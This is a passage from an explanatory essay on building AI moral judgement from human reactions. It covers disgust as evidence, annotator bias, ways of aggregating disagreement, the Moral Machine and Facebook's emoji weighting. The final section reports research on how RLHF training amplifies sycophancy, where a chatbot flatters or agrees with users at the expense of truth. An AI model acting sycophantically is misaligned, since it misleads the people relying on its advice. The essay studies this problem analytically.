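Hadfield accepts that many communities have terrible values, but calls this "the human problem" and says engineers cannot solve it by installing better values in a machine. Hadfield treats whether AI agents should help to change norms as a separate question, which people should settle through their institutions. These institutions include everyday arguments about what is acceptable, so a competent system would track the arguments as well as the punishments. It might then learn that half the hospital thinks the nurse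 was treated unfairly. That is an improvement, but the system would still have learned only that people disagree, and would have no basis for judging which side is right.

Fixed values are open to the same problem, since the people who write them may share the prejudices of their time, but they give a system something to compare a group's behaviour with. Hadfield's approach works well for norms such as queueing or funeral dress, where what the group enforces is most of what there is to know. The nurse's case requires a standard that doesn't come from the sanctions themselves. Young children seem to have such a standard, since they condemn hitting even when adults allow it.

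## When a reaction is evidence that an act is wrong

The staff who shun the nurse for reporting the lying doctor disapprove of the report. Their disapproval might make the report wrong, just as a club's members can make ties compulsory by insisting on them. It might instead be evidence that the report was wrong for some other reason. Or it might be only an effect of the report, with no bearing on whether it was wrong. The recorded data would look the same in all three cases, so a developer has to choose between these views on other grounds.

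### What each view requires of training

If reactions make acts wrong, a model that predicts everyone's reactions perfectly has nothing more to learn about morality. Other models can go wrong only by learning from too few people or from the wrong ones. This view suits norms such as queueing, but it is hard to accept for lies about cancer, because a hospital could make such lies right by teaching its staff to admire them. Hume and Smith avoided that result by judging acts by how informed and disinterested observers would react.

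If reactions are evidence, a negative reaction suggests that an act is wrong but doesn't make it wrong, and the reaction may be mistaken. The developer then needs to know how often people react this way to wrong acts and how often to acts that are not wrong. The trained system should act on the probability that an act is wrong, which other evidence, such as the scan, can raise or lower.

If reactions are only effects of an act, a model that predicts them can still be useful, for example to a hospital that wants to know which announcements will upset people, but it would be a mistake to call its output a moral evaluation. Some distress at suffering may be only an effect. Nichols mentions one interpretation of newborns' crying in which another baby's distress makes the infant distressed on its own account. Similarly, an adult may feel faint at the sight of a needle, but the faintness is not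 evidence that vaccination is wrong.

### Feelings that fit and feelings that don't

On the evidence view, it matters whether a feeling is right about its object, or "fitting", as philosophers call it. Fear fits dangerous things, so a person's panic at a harmless spider is real fear but unfitting. The deceived patient's gratitude is also unfitting, because the doctor did the patient no favour.

Whether a feeling fits is a separate question from whether it is morally good to have it. In a 2000 paper that Yao calls "now-canonical", Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson warned philosophers against the "moralistic fallacy", their name for inferring that an emotion is inaccurate because it would be wrong to feel it. Envying a rival may be bad, for example, but that does not show that the rival has nothing worth envying. Likewise, the nurse's anger at the lying doctor could be fitting even if it would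 be out of place at the bedside, where it would frighten the patient.

The fallacy is easy to build into a questionnaire. "How should a person feel about this?" may lead some annotators to say whether anger would be accurate and others to say whether it would be kind, useful or polite. In *Moral anger, disgust, but also sadness*, Vives, Thébault Guiochon and colleagues (2026) asked people which emotions they would expect an observer of a wrong to show, and they acknowledge that the answers may reflect social norms about what one ought to feel. Such answers are suitable for studying those norms, but a model trained on them would learn some of the norms along with moral evaluations.

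Even a fitting emotion may have nothing to do with wrongness. According to *Rational Sentimentalism*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of D'Arms and Jacobson's later work, their theory holds that a thing is disgusting if it merits disgust, whether or not it causes any. An infected wound presumably merits disgust, but a nurse does nothing wrong by dressing it.

Anger and guilt are more closely connected to morality. Some philosophers, including Allan Gibbard, analyse a wrong act as one for which guilt and anger are fitting. If they are right, an annotator who says that anger would fit an act has already called it wrong. Asking whether anger is fitting would then be asking for a moral judgement, so it could not provide a way to get moral labels from people's feelings alone.

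### How much a disgusted reaction is worth

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what the evidence view involves. Suppose that 10% of the acts in a dataset are wrong and the rest are harmless. People feel disgust at 60% of the wrong acts and 15% of the harmless ones. If someone reacts to an act with disgust, the probability that it is wrong is

P(wrong | disgust) = (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.15) = 0.06 / 0.195 ≈ 0.31.

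In an example with 1,000 acts, 100 are wrong, and people react with disgust to 60 of those and to 135 of the 900 harmless ones. Disgust is evidence that an act is wrong, since it raises the probability from 10% to 31%. But a system that labeled every act that disgusts people "wrong" would mislabel more than two-thirds of them. The result also depends on how common wrong acts are. If only 1% of acts were wrong and people reacted at the same rates, disgust would raise the probability to about 4%.

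To measure the 60% and the 15%, a developer needs a set of acts whose moral status is already settled, which means relying on some other source of moral judgement. A few hundred clear cases might be enough for a rough estimate. But people may react differently to contested acts, which are the ones a developer most needs help with.

Reactions from more people can make the evidence much stronger if their errors are independent. Disgust is four times as likely after a wrong act as after a harmless one, so each independent disgusted reaction quadruples the odds that the act is wrong. The odds start at 1 to 9, rise to 16 to 9 (a probability of 64%) after two such reactions, and reach about 116,500 to 1 after ten.

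Now suppose that the ten people grew up in the same town and all learned to find a minority's food revolting. The harmless acts that disgust one of them disgust the other nine as well. If all ten always react alike, the first reaction predicts the rest, so the other nine add no evidence and the probability that the act is wrong stays at 31%.

Real groups fall somewhere in between. A formula that survey statisticians use for the precision of an average gives a rough idea of how much a group is worth:

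effective number of people = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Here n is the number of people, and ρ is the correlation between two people's reactions after accounting for whether the act is wrong. With ρ = 0.5, ten people give as much evidence as 1.8 independent people, and a thousand give as much as just under two. Recruiting one person from a different town would help more than recruiting another thousand neighbours. Discarding the items on which annotators disagree, as ETHICS did with its pleasantness rankings, does not solve this problem, because annotators who share a prejudice agree with each other.

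The strength of the evidence may also vary between populations. *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025) combined 78 studies of whether moral violations cause disgust. The effect was 0.62 standard deviations in American studies and 0.19 in studies from Asian countries, where it was not statistically significant. There were only eight Asian studies and their results varied a lot, but a developer who estimated the 60% in Ohio should not assume that it holds in Shanghai.

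### Kass, Nussbaum and the authority of disgust

Disgust has been studied in many experiments, and the bioethicist Leon Kass famously defended it as a moral guide. *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1998), written after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, argued for a ban on cloning humans. Kass observed that people usually described the prospect with words like "revolting" and "grotesque". He held that in crucial cases repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom" that reason cannot fully put into words. In his view, people who cannot say what is wrong with incest or cannibalism are still right to be horrified.

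Kass stressed that the reaction to cloning came from believers and atheists, and from scientists as well as the general public. This has some force, because such different people are less likely to have inherited the same prejudice. But they had also seen many of the same films about clones, so their reactions may not have been fully independent. His argument is weaker when it uses rape and murder as further examples of horror that needs no justification. Anyone can say what is wrong with murder, so our horror at it doesn't show that horror is reliable when we can't give reasons.

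The philosopher Martha Nussbaum replied that disgust deserves no role in moral or legal judgement, although anger and guilt do. Anger involves the thought that someone has done harm, which other people can check. Disgust involves the thought of contamination, and people have felt it towards Jews, lower castes and gay men who had harmed nobody. Some liberals disagree with Nussbaum, including the legal scholar Dan Kahan, who argued in 1998 that people need disgust to recognise and oppose cruelty.

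In the Bayesian example, this dispute is largely about the 15% rate of disgust at harmless acts. If Nussbaum is right, the rate is far higher for harmless acts by despised groups. If it reached 60% for them, disgust would be as common at their harmless acts as at their wrong ones, and would be no evidence that an act of theirs was wrong. Disgust could still be good evidence elsewhere, but a developer would have to know for which acts it is reliable.

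Repugnance also fades. Kass complained that films, jokes and familiarity with in vitro fertilisation had made people less resistant to cloning, and quoted Dostoevsky's line that "man gets used to everything". He saw this as a loss of insight, but someone who thinks in vitro fertilisation is harmless would say that the early disgust at it was an error, which familiarity corrected. A dataset of reactions would record the change, but not whether people had lost an insight or corrected an error.

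### Bad smells and bitter drinks

A separate worry is that disgust from an unrelated source might affect moral verdicts, so that an annotator working beside a full bin would condemn more acts. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) distinguishes three hypotheses: immoral acts cause disgust, unrelated disgust makes people judge wrong acts more harshly, and disgust is enough to make people condemn acts they would otherwise consider neutral.

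Landy and Goodwin combined 50 published and unpublished experiments to test whether disgust unrelated to an act makes people judge it more harshly. The average effect was very small, at 0.11 standard deviations. It fell to about zero (−0.01) when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. They argue that even 0.11 is best read as an upper limit because of flaws common in these experiments.

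The effect had looked strongest for tastes and smells. In a well-known 2011 experiment with 57 people, those who drank a bitter herbal tonic judged acts 1.09 standard deviations more harshly than those who drank water. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,137 people in 11 studies, reported in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*. Participants drank the tonic, fruit punch or water, then rated six acts, including a man eating his dead dog and a politician taking bribes. The combined effects were smaller than the original ones, and none differed significantly from zero. In one further analysis, the tonic produced harsher ratings than water but not than punch. Ghelfi and colleagues conclude that the theory has little to no support.

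Salvo and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in a second analysis, of 101 studies, with an average effect of 0.40. But their analysis left out unpublished work and included the 2011 experiment without its replication. Also, 40 of the studies measured how easily disgusted people are in general, and most studies of that kind cannot show causation. When disgust was induced during the study, the effect was 0.30. The effect was −0.03 in the eight studies where the disgust had no particular target and people were judging others, and 0.68 in twelve studies where the disgust was directed at other people.

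The two reviews therefore disagree less than their averages suggest. Disgust unrelated to the act being judged, such as disgust at a smell, seems to have little effect on moral judgement, which also fits the fart-spray result in children. People collecting verdicts can therefore worry less about the annotator's surroundings. This does not settle the argument between Kass and Nussbaum, which was about disgust at the act itself or at the people involved.

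Calling an act disgusting may not be enough to make people condemn it. In an experiment in *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm*, people read about someone who went to a crowded festival while ill. They moralised the behaviour more when the description made it sound harmful, but not when it made the illness sound disgusting. The seven-year-olds studied by Rottman and colleagues did condemn harmless acts that an adult called disgusting. This may be because children are easier to sway, or because a speaker's own disgust matters more than unpleasant details in a description.

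### Anger at the harm, disgust at the person

Disgust at an act may be a response to the character of the person who did it. *Beyond Purity*, an earlier study by the psychologists Roger Giner-Sorolla and Hanah Chapman, compared cruelty to an animal with domestic abuse. People judged the abuse to be more wrong, and it was associated with more anger. The animal cruelty was associated with more disgust, apparently because it suggested a worse character. A model that used disgust to rank how wrong these acts are would therefore rank the animal cruelty as worse, contrary to the participants' own judgments.

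In *Dark personality traits spark moral disgust even when nobody gets hurt*, Dolan (2026) reports three experiments that Giner-Sorolla and Daqing Liu published in the *European Journal of Social Psychology*. In the first, 191 British adults read about offences such as swearing in public or making a false insurance claim. A bystander criticised the offender, who then either showed pleasure at other people's distress, denied doing harm, expressed regret or did not react. The researchers asked participants to match their feelings to photographs of angry and disgusted faces, because people often use "disgusted" to mean "angry".

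After the researchers controlled for anger, disgust averaged 4.20 on a seven-point scale when the offender enjoyed the distress and 3.11 when the offender was sorry. After they controlled for disgust, anger did not differ significantly between the offender's four responses. This is consistent with anger following harm, since the offence was the same each time. Across the three experiments, Liu and Giner-Sorolla found that disgust followed signs of bad character, even when nobody was hurt, while anger followed the harm. They measured character ratings and disgust in the same people, so the claim that character judgments cause disgust rests partly on theory.

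The division is less clear in other work. Vives and colleagues described the same wrongs in two ways, such as "a person trips someone on the street" and "a person is tripped by someone on the street". They predicted that people would expect more disgust when the sentence focused on the perpetrator and more anger when it focused on the victim. Their first study partly supported this prediction, but the pattern did not appear in the second. Participants often expected anger with either wording, and focusing on the victim also led them to expect sadness. This is a weaker test of the theory than Liu and Giner-Sorolla's, because changing a sentence's grammar reveals little about anyone's character, and participants were predicting other people's emotions.

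If the distinction holds even roughly, a dataset should record anger and disgust separately. In the insurance example, two identical frauds would get different disgust scores because one fraudster gloated. That difference is noise in a label for the fraud, but it could help someone decide whether to trust the fraudster with money. A single "negative reaction" score would combine anger and disgust, and a hospital using it might penalise a cold but honest doctor more than a charming liar.

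### Quick glances and suspected machines

Developers like quick reactions because they are cheap to collect, and evidence suggests they are consistent. De Freitas and Hafri (2024, *Moral thin-slicing*) showed people pictures of social interactions for less than a tenth of a second. Viewers reliably identified moral transgressions, and their judgements agreed surprisingly well with those of people who had unlimited time. In four studies, the researchers traced this to how quickly viewers work out who is doing what to whom, and how harmful it is.

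The agreement between the quick and unhurried judgements does not show that either set is correct. Both groups saw the same pictures, which, like the silent video clips, lack context however long people look at them. De Freitas and Hafri list intentions and justifying reasons among the things that affect moral judgement, and a photograph may show neither. The result means that hurrying annotators may make little difference when they judge pictures of physical harm, but it does not show that people can judge other kinds of wrong, such as a doctor's lie, at a glance.

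People's reactions to a moral assessment can also depend on who they think wrote it. In *The Moral Turing Test*, Basile Garcia, Crystal Qian and Stefano Palminteri (2024) had 230 people read moral assessments written by humans or language models. Participants guessed the source of each assessment and said whether they agreed with it. They generally preferred the models' assessments, but agreed less with those they believed came from a machine. Some may have guessed that a machine wrote an assessment because they disagreed with it. Randomly labelling assessments as human or AI would test whether the belief itself lowers agreement.

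When chatbot developers ask users to rate moral advice, the users know that they are talking to a machine, so a low rating may mean that the advice was bad or that the user dislikes taking moral advice from software. Developers can remove this confound by hiding the source from paid annotators, but that can also hide relevant information. For example, a letter of apology may deserve a different judgement if the sender had a program write it.

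### Better reactions and what they cost

Designers could respond to all these problems by collecting reactions from people who know the facts, have no stake in the outcome and have thought about the act. Each condition makes the data more expensive and gives the designer more to decide.

Informing annotators is the easiest to justify, because a person who has read the scan will not be grateful for the lie. But someone has to find the facts, and annotators need time to read them. An annotator who spends ten minutes on a case instead of twenty seconds judges one-thirtieth as many, so the time needed for a million quick verdicts is enough for only about 33,000 informed ones. This may be worthwhile, since Delphi lost little accuracy when it was trained on only a small fraction of its data. Deciding which facts to include is harder. Telling annotators that the doctor has worked for thirty hours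 without sleep will soften some verdicts, and whether it should is itself a moral question.

Requiring impartiality is more awkward, because the people with a stake in a question often know the most about it. A rule that excluded everyone with an interest in slavery would have excluded the slaves along with their owners. A less drastic method is to present the same conflict twice, with the parties' identities swapped, and set aside verdicts that change. An annotator who excuses a lie by a local doctor but condemns the same lie by a foreign one would fail this test. The method doubles the annotation work and detects only the biases the designer thought to look for.

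Choosing virtuous annotators does not fully solve the problem either. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, D'Arms and Jacobson deny that virtue is a standard of fittingness, because virtuous people do not fear everything that is fearsome or laugh at every joke that is funny. Their point is about emotions like fear and amusement, and good people may still be better judges of wrongness. But the designer needs a view about what goodness is to identify good people.

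Testing whether a reaction survives reflection takes longest. A developer could ask for a first reaction, show the annotator the best objections to it, and ask again a week later. Some annotators would drop out, and the answers would depend on which objections the developer picked. For example, people asked about human cloning in 1997 might have reached different views after reading Kass than after reading the two bioethicists who, as Kass recounts, defended it before a US government commission. Kass would also reject the premise that a reaction is more trustworthy if it survives argument, because he thinks people can be argued out of a sound repugnance they cannot defend.

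Developers can collect fewer informed reactions by training a model on a small number of cases for which people gave both raw and informed reactions, then having it predict how the informed reaction would differ in other cases. They can test these predictions when it is possible to give people the missing facts and ask them again. They can't do this for the reaction of a person who knew everything relevant and had no biases, because there is no such person to ask, so the developers' description of that person would determine much of the answer. If they keep the raw reactions alongside the adjusted ones, critics can at least see how much the developers' choices changed the result.

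## Combining the reactions of people who disagree

Well-informed people with nothing at stake can still disagree about an act, and a system that has to choose needs one answer. Suppose a hospital asks 100 people about telling a family a grave diagnosis before telling the patient. They rate the practice from −3 (strongly object) to +3 (strongly approve). Sixty people approve mildly and give it +1, while forty object strongly and give it −3. A majority vote approves the practice by 60 to 40, but the mean rating condemns it:

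(60 × 1 + 40 × (−3)) / 100 = −0.6.

Both calculations are correct. Asking another thousand people with the same mix of views would not change either result, so the hospital has to decide which one to use.

### What each rule assumes

A vote doesn't count how strongly people feel, so a lukewarm majority always beats a minority with a great deal to lose. The mean does count strength, and here it turns negative once the objectors' average rating drops below −1.5. But it treats one person's −3 as cancelling three other people's +1s, and nobody can check whether that is right, because some people use the ends of a scale freely and others hardly ever do. The mean also gives a strong objection the same weight whatever its cause. The forty may object because doctors once hid a diagnosis from them, or because they look down on cultures in which the family is told first.

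Using the mean also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the sixty find out how the hospital combines the ratings and all answer +3, the mean rises to +0.6 and they get the result they want. The median, which is the middle rating when the ratings are listed in order, is harder to manipulate. It stays positive however strongly the forty object, which also means it doesn't reflect how much they mind.

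The choice of rule depends partly on why anyone consults a crowd. Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) separates two common reasons, fairness, since people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and accuracy, the hope that many people judge better than one. Fairness favours equal votes, while accuracy favours giving more weight to people who judge well, though identifying them requires a moral standard that does not come from the crowd. Talat and colleagues' objection that moral errors need not cancel out counts only against the accuracy reason.

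Developers have five main options:

| Rule | Result in the hospital example | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Approve | Equal votes | The size of the minority and the strength of its objection |
| Mean rating | −0.6, condemn | Strength of feeling | Whether people disagreed at all |
| Predicted distribution | 60% at +1, 40% at −3 | The split and the strength of feeling | Who disagrees, and a decision |
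| Model of each annotator | 100 separate predictions | Who disagrees | A decision, and anyone who never annotated |
| Chosen jury | Depends on who gets a seat | A decision, and a record of whose views produced it | The views of people without a seat |

### What Reddit shows about disagreement

"Am I the Asshole?", the Reddit forum that supplied many of Delphi's situations, is a popular source of data on disagreement because many strangers judge the same real quarrel. The forum's official verdicts summarize their opinions poorly. As Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Are You the A-hole?*, a bot adopts the verdict of the most upvoted comment after 18 hours, so even a good argument posted later doesn't change the verdict.

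Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, kept the individual verdicts instead. They collected 51,776 judgements by commenters on 1,618 dilemmas and put each dilemma to ten language models as many times as commenters had judged it. They compared the share of "acceptable" answers from the models with the share from the commenters. OpenAI's models, which came closest, were off by 25 percentage points on average. They did well when nearly all the commenters agreed, but the gap grew to 34 points when commenters were almost evenly divided, often because a model gave the same verdict nearly every time. The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values, such as autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for the commenters' top ten. Prompting the models with values that people tend to raise on a given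 topic improved the match by 64.3%. Newer models may do better.

Reddit commenters can see what others have written, so even a perfect prediction of a thread would not show what people think on their own. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, tested how much a tally of other people's verdicts alone can affect judgments. They used 135 dilemmas with 54,827 Reddit verdicts, and each of their 2,159 participants judged two dilemmas. Participants gave a verdict and a confidence rating, saw how the Reddit users had divided, and then answered again. A control group did a topic-selection task for each dilemma instead of seeing other people's verdicts.

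In the control group, 5.3% of judgements weakened, meaning the person changed their verdict or became less confident. Seeing the split, without any arguments, raised this to 15.9%. Among people who had room to become more confident, it also raised the share who did so from 8.6% to 25.9%. Some participants also saw how certain each side sounded, and those in the minority held firmer when their own side sounded at least as certain as the majority. Chen and colleagues note that this could help a minority resist pressure, but could also protect a mistake from correction.

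Developers should therefore collect each verdict before showing anyone the tally, so that the verdicts stay independent. The finding also suggests a problem with printing a predicted distribution, because a chatbot that reports "60% of people approve" may change the opinions its developers collect next.

Munir and colleagues tried to weigh commenters' reasoning rather than count their votes. For 600 sharply divided posts, they had GPT-5.1 record whether each comment implied that the poster did harm, intended it, showed empathy or apologised. The model also scored how well each comment was argued. A solver then chose the yes-or-no answers on these four points that conflicted least with the comments, giving more weight to better-argued ones, and fixed rules turned the answers into a verdict. This verdict differed from the forum's official one 62% of the time, and independent evaluators agreed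 with the system in 86% of cases.

This is still a kind of vote, because on each question the solver in effect adds up the weights on either side and the heavier side wins. A comment can weigh from 2 to 50, so GPT-5.1's scores can give one commenter 25 times the influence of another. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik distinguish social aggregation, which combines different people's views, from moral aggregation, which combines different values. Munir and colleagues' system does both. Its designers chose the weighting and decided that intentional harm makes the poster guilty even if the poster apologised.

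### When people are judging different situations

Some apparent disagreement comes from putting different acts under one label. People who seem divided about lying may all accept a lie told to protect a refugee and reject one told to sell a broken car. In December 2025, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues published *Morality is Contextual*, which describes a system designed to learn such distinctions. They wrote 300 scenarios, 50 for each of six acts, including stealing, euthanasia and lying out of self-interest. They asked 101 participants whether they would blame the act, support it or stay neutral.

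For each act, the system groups scenarios on which people divided in similar proportions. A language model then looks for features that the scenarios in a group share, and the system uses those features to assign new scenarios to groups. Its predictions matched the most common human answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% when the researchers asked language models directly for a verdict. That baseline is weak, since random guessing among three answers would score 33%. The comparison also tests only whether the system predicts the most common answer, although the method starts from the proportion of people who gave each answer.

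The system's advantage is that people can inspect its features, and the researchers' own example shows why they should. A farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards the barn late at night. About 59% of participants supported the farmer and 18% blamed him. The features listed for this scenario include "armed attacker", a detail that matters greatly in judging the shooting, but the printed scenario doesn't mention a weapon. Either the language model added the weapon or the printed version leaves it out.

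### Modelling annotators and choosing juries

A developer who wants to know who disagrees can train a model to predict each annotator's labels separately. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) used 35,108 tweets that 23 annotators had labelled for five moral concerns, such as care, fairness and purity. The annotators judged which values a tweet expressed, not whether an act was wrong, but they still disagreed a good deal. A standard model makes one prediction per tweet, but Ren and colleagues added a set of numbers for each annotator that adjusts the prediction to that person. The average F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100, rose from 62.6 to 72.8.

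The detailed model lost its advantage when Ren and colleagues needed a single answer. They averaged its predictions for all 23 annotators, and it did substantially worse than the standard model at matching the combined human labels. They say this is because most annotators had seen only some of the topics, so the model had to guess how they would label tweets unlike any they had read.

It is also unclear how much of what the model learned was about the annotators' moral views. A simpler version, which learned only how readily each annotator uses each label, scored 66.8, and plain counts of the annotators' past labels worked about as well. Someone who rarely ticks "purity" may care little about purity or may just tick few labels in general. The researchers had no information about the annotators' politics or values that could show which explanation was right.

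*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) uses models of individual annotators to reach a decision. The data came from 17,280 people who rated 107,620 social media comments for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4. A developer specifies who should fill the twelve seats on a jury, for example by gender, race and politics. The system draws 100 juries that match this specification, predicts how each juror would rate a new comment, averages the ratings within each jury and takes the median of the 100 averages.

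Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model. Among the racial groups, the error fell most for Black annotators, from 1.12 to 0.65. Gordon and colleagues then asked content moderators to design juries, and could analyse sixteen of them. The share of non-white people on these juries was 2.9 times their share among the original annotators. The juries reversed 13.6% of the decisions, mostly on comments that had divided the annotators more than usual.

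In the hospital example, whoever assigns the jury seats has a lot of power over the verdict. If k of the twelve jurors come from the forty objectors, the jury's mean rating is (12 − 4k)/12. With two objectors it is +0.33, with three it is exactly 0, and with four it is −0.33. A developer who knows roughly how each group will react can therefore turn a positive verdict negative by giving objectors two more seats. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that racist jurors would produce a racist model, and they want organisations to publish the make-up of their juries. That is a real improvement on a majority label, which also depends on who rates the examples but leaves the make-up of that group to chance. The annotators of the toxicity data were 74% white, and Delphi's were mostly white too.

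The method is less like a jury than its name suggests. Real jurors hear evidence, argue and sometimes change their minds, but the jurors in this method never meet. The system predicts their votes from ratings they gave to other comments.

### Forty million decisions about cars

The Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare, shows that a huge sample does not remove these problems. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players saw a car with failed brakes and chose between two outcomes, each of which killed somebody. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, sex and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

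The players were volunteers who came across the website. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) reports that most of those who answered a survey about themselves were under 30 and that men outnumbered women. Suppose that 70% of younger people and 40% of older people favour some choice, and that the population is half young and half old. True support is 55%, but a sample that is 80% young would give an estimate of 64%. Collecting forty million answers instead of a thousand would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

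Researchers can correct for age by giving older players more weight, and Awad and colleagues ran a similar correction. They also found that players' age, sex, income and other traits had little effect on their preferences and never reversed one. But this method cannot correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as those that make a person enjoy a game about fatal crashes. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers should not treat the results as conclusive.

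The results depend on the design of the game as well as the sample. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the game's format makes players appear to want lives treated unequally. A player who thinks a car should ignore age and status has no option to say so and must still choose who dies.

Countries differed too. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 of them by their players' preferences and found three clusters. The Western one covers North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America and some places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) gives scores for four countries, on a scale where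 0 is the weakest preference among 117 countries and 1 is the strongest:

| Preference | USA | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing more people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Sparing the young | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Sparing people of higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japan's 0.00 means that Japanese players had the weakest preference for saving more people, not that they had none. A single worldwide average would fit few of these countries well. It would also reflect mainly the countries with the most players, since the samples ranged from 101 to 448,125 people per country. If cars followed a separate average for each country, they could reproduce local inequality in their choice of whom to save, because players in countries with more economic inequality tended to favour saving high-status people more strongly. Germany's ethics commission on automated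 driving said that cars must not choose between people by personal features such as age, which rules out using either kind of average for those features.

#### How averaging shrinks a minority's share

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) fitted a separate model to each of 1.3 million players, using about fourteen choices from each. Each model is a list of weights, one for every feature of a crash, and the simplest way to combine the models is to average the lists. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analyzed how this averaging affects a minority.

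They treat each group's list of weights as an arrow of length 1, so that the angle between two arrows measures how much the groups disagree. The average is an arrow that lies between them but closer to the majority's. Among the cases on which the groups disagree, the minority gets its way in this share:

(angle between the majority and the average) / (angle between the majority and the minority).

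If a 30% minority's arrow is at right angles to the majority's, the average arrow lies about 23 degrees from the majority's, so the minority wins 23/90 of the disputes, or 26%. If the two arrows are 150 degrees apart, its share falls to 13%. The minority therefore has less influence the more it disagrees with the majority, even if everyone answers honestly. If the groups can misreport their preferences, the process may never settle, and if it does, the majority wins every dispute.

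Feffer and colleagues discuss picking one person at random and following their preferences instead. The minority would then win 30% of disputes, and nobody would gain by lying. But few people would want a lottery to decide who dies in a crash, and the person picked could have monstrous views.

### Those who are never asked

All of these rules combine reactions only from people who were consulted. Seth Baum calls the question of whose views to include "standing", and argues that designers cannot avoid it. Surveys of adults leave out the roughly one quarter of the world's population that is under 15, and people who are not yet born cannot answer any survey. A self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers' approval also gets no signal from other people affected by its pollution. Baum cites a finding that programming alone can change a self-driving car's energy efficiency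 by 13%, which would make a large difference across a worldwide fleet.

Animals and infants can't put their reactions into words, so a dataset of verdicts leaves them out. A developer could record their cries and movements, which would provide evidence of suffering that no adult's opinion can replace. But these recordings would not be moral evaluations, since a dog may howl at a vet who is saving its life.

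A developer could appoint stand-ins for those who cannot speak for themselves. Parents might answer for children, a biologist for hens and a panel for future generations, perhaps with reserved seats on a jury. Baum thinks leaving children out may do limited harm as long as their parents have a say, because parents invest so much in their children's success. Future generations have weaker protection, since people tend to value distant events less than present ones.

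The objection is that whoever enters ratings for absent people decides the outcome. Suppose 100 people rate a cheap landfill +1, and in eighty years it will leak into the water of 50 people who are not yet born. If a stand-in enters −1 for each of them, the mean is +0.33 and the landfill goes ahead. If the stand-in enters −3 for each, the mean falls to −0.33 and the landfill is rejected. Keeping the −1 but assuming that 200 people will live there gives the same result. No future resident can correct the rating or the headcount. Because future people could vastly outnumber the living, a stand-in who counted them all equally could outvote everyone alive.

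Leaving out the future residents does not avoid this, because it amounts to entering a zero for each of them. Somebody has to make the first decision about who counts. Baum's example is women's suffrage in the United States, where women first got the vote because men voted for it. An AI system that asks its existing annotators whether hens should count has the same problem. People also have an incentive to manipulate the first decision. Baum's later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could try to change a system's values by changing who makes up society, even through fertility policy or genocide.

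Developers can at least show how much the result depends on the stand-in by asking several, chosen by people who disagree with one another, and publishing the result under each. If every plausible stand-in rejects the landfill, the choice among them matters little. If they split, the town knows that its decision depends on how much weight to give people who are not yet born, and its residents can argue about that directly. Developers could also keep some questions out of the count, for instance with a fixed limit on how much suffering a farm may cause. Such a limit would protect hens from a careless stand-in, although a human would still have to set it.

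## What happens when a system is trained to win approval

A system can base its decisions on a single number that combines people's reactions, as Facebook's ranking algorithm did with emoji. Nieman Lab (2021) summarises a *Washington Post* investigation of leaked company documents, which found that the algorithm had counted an emoji such as "love", "sad" or "angry" as five likes, because the company reasoned that a post with such reactions had made a stronger impression. An employee asked whether this would fill people's feeds with controversial posts, and in 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. When Facebook eventually cut the weight of the angry emoji to zero, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and they were as active as before.

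Anger can be a moral reaction, but Facebook treated the angry emoji only as a sign of interest, so a post could rank higher by making people angry. Giving the emoji a negative weight would have penalized accurate reports of crimes, since they also make readers angry.

### Why raising a score differs from predicting it

Unlike Facebook's algorithm, which chose among posts that people had already written, a chatbot writes its own replies, and training can change what it writes. Developers commonly train it with a reward model based on people's choices between replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how this method can turn a slight bias in people's choices into a strong habit of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or good advice.

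The usual training objective rewards high scores and penalises the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. If π₀(y | x) is the probability that the original chatbot gives reply y to message x, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score, the ideal result of training is a chatbot whose probabilities are

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y)).

Here β is the optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly training favours high scores over staying close to the original.

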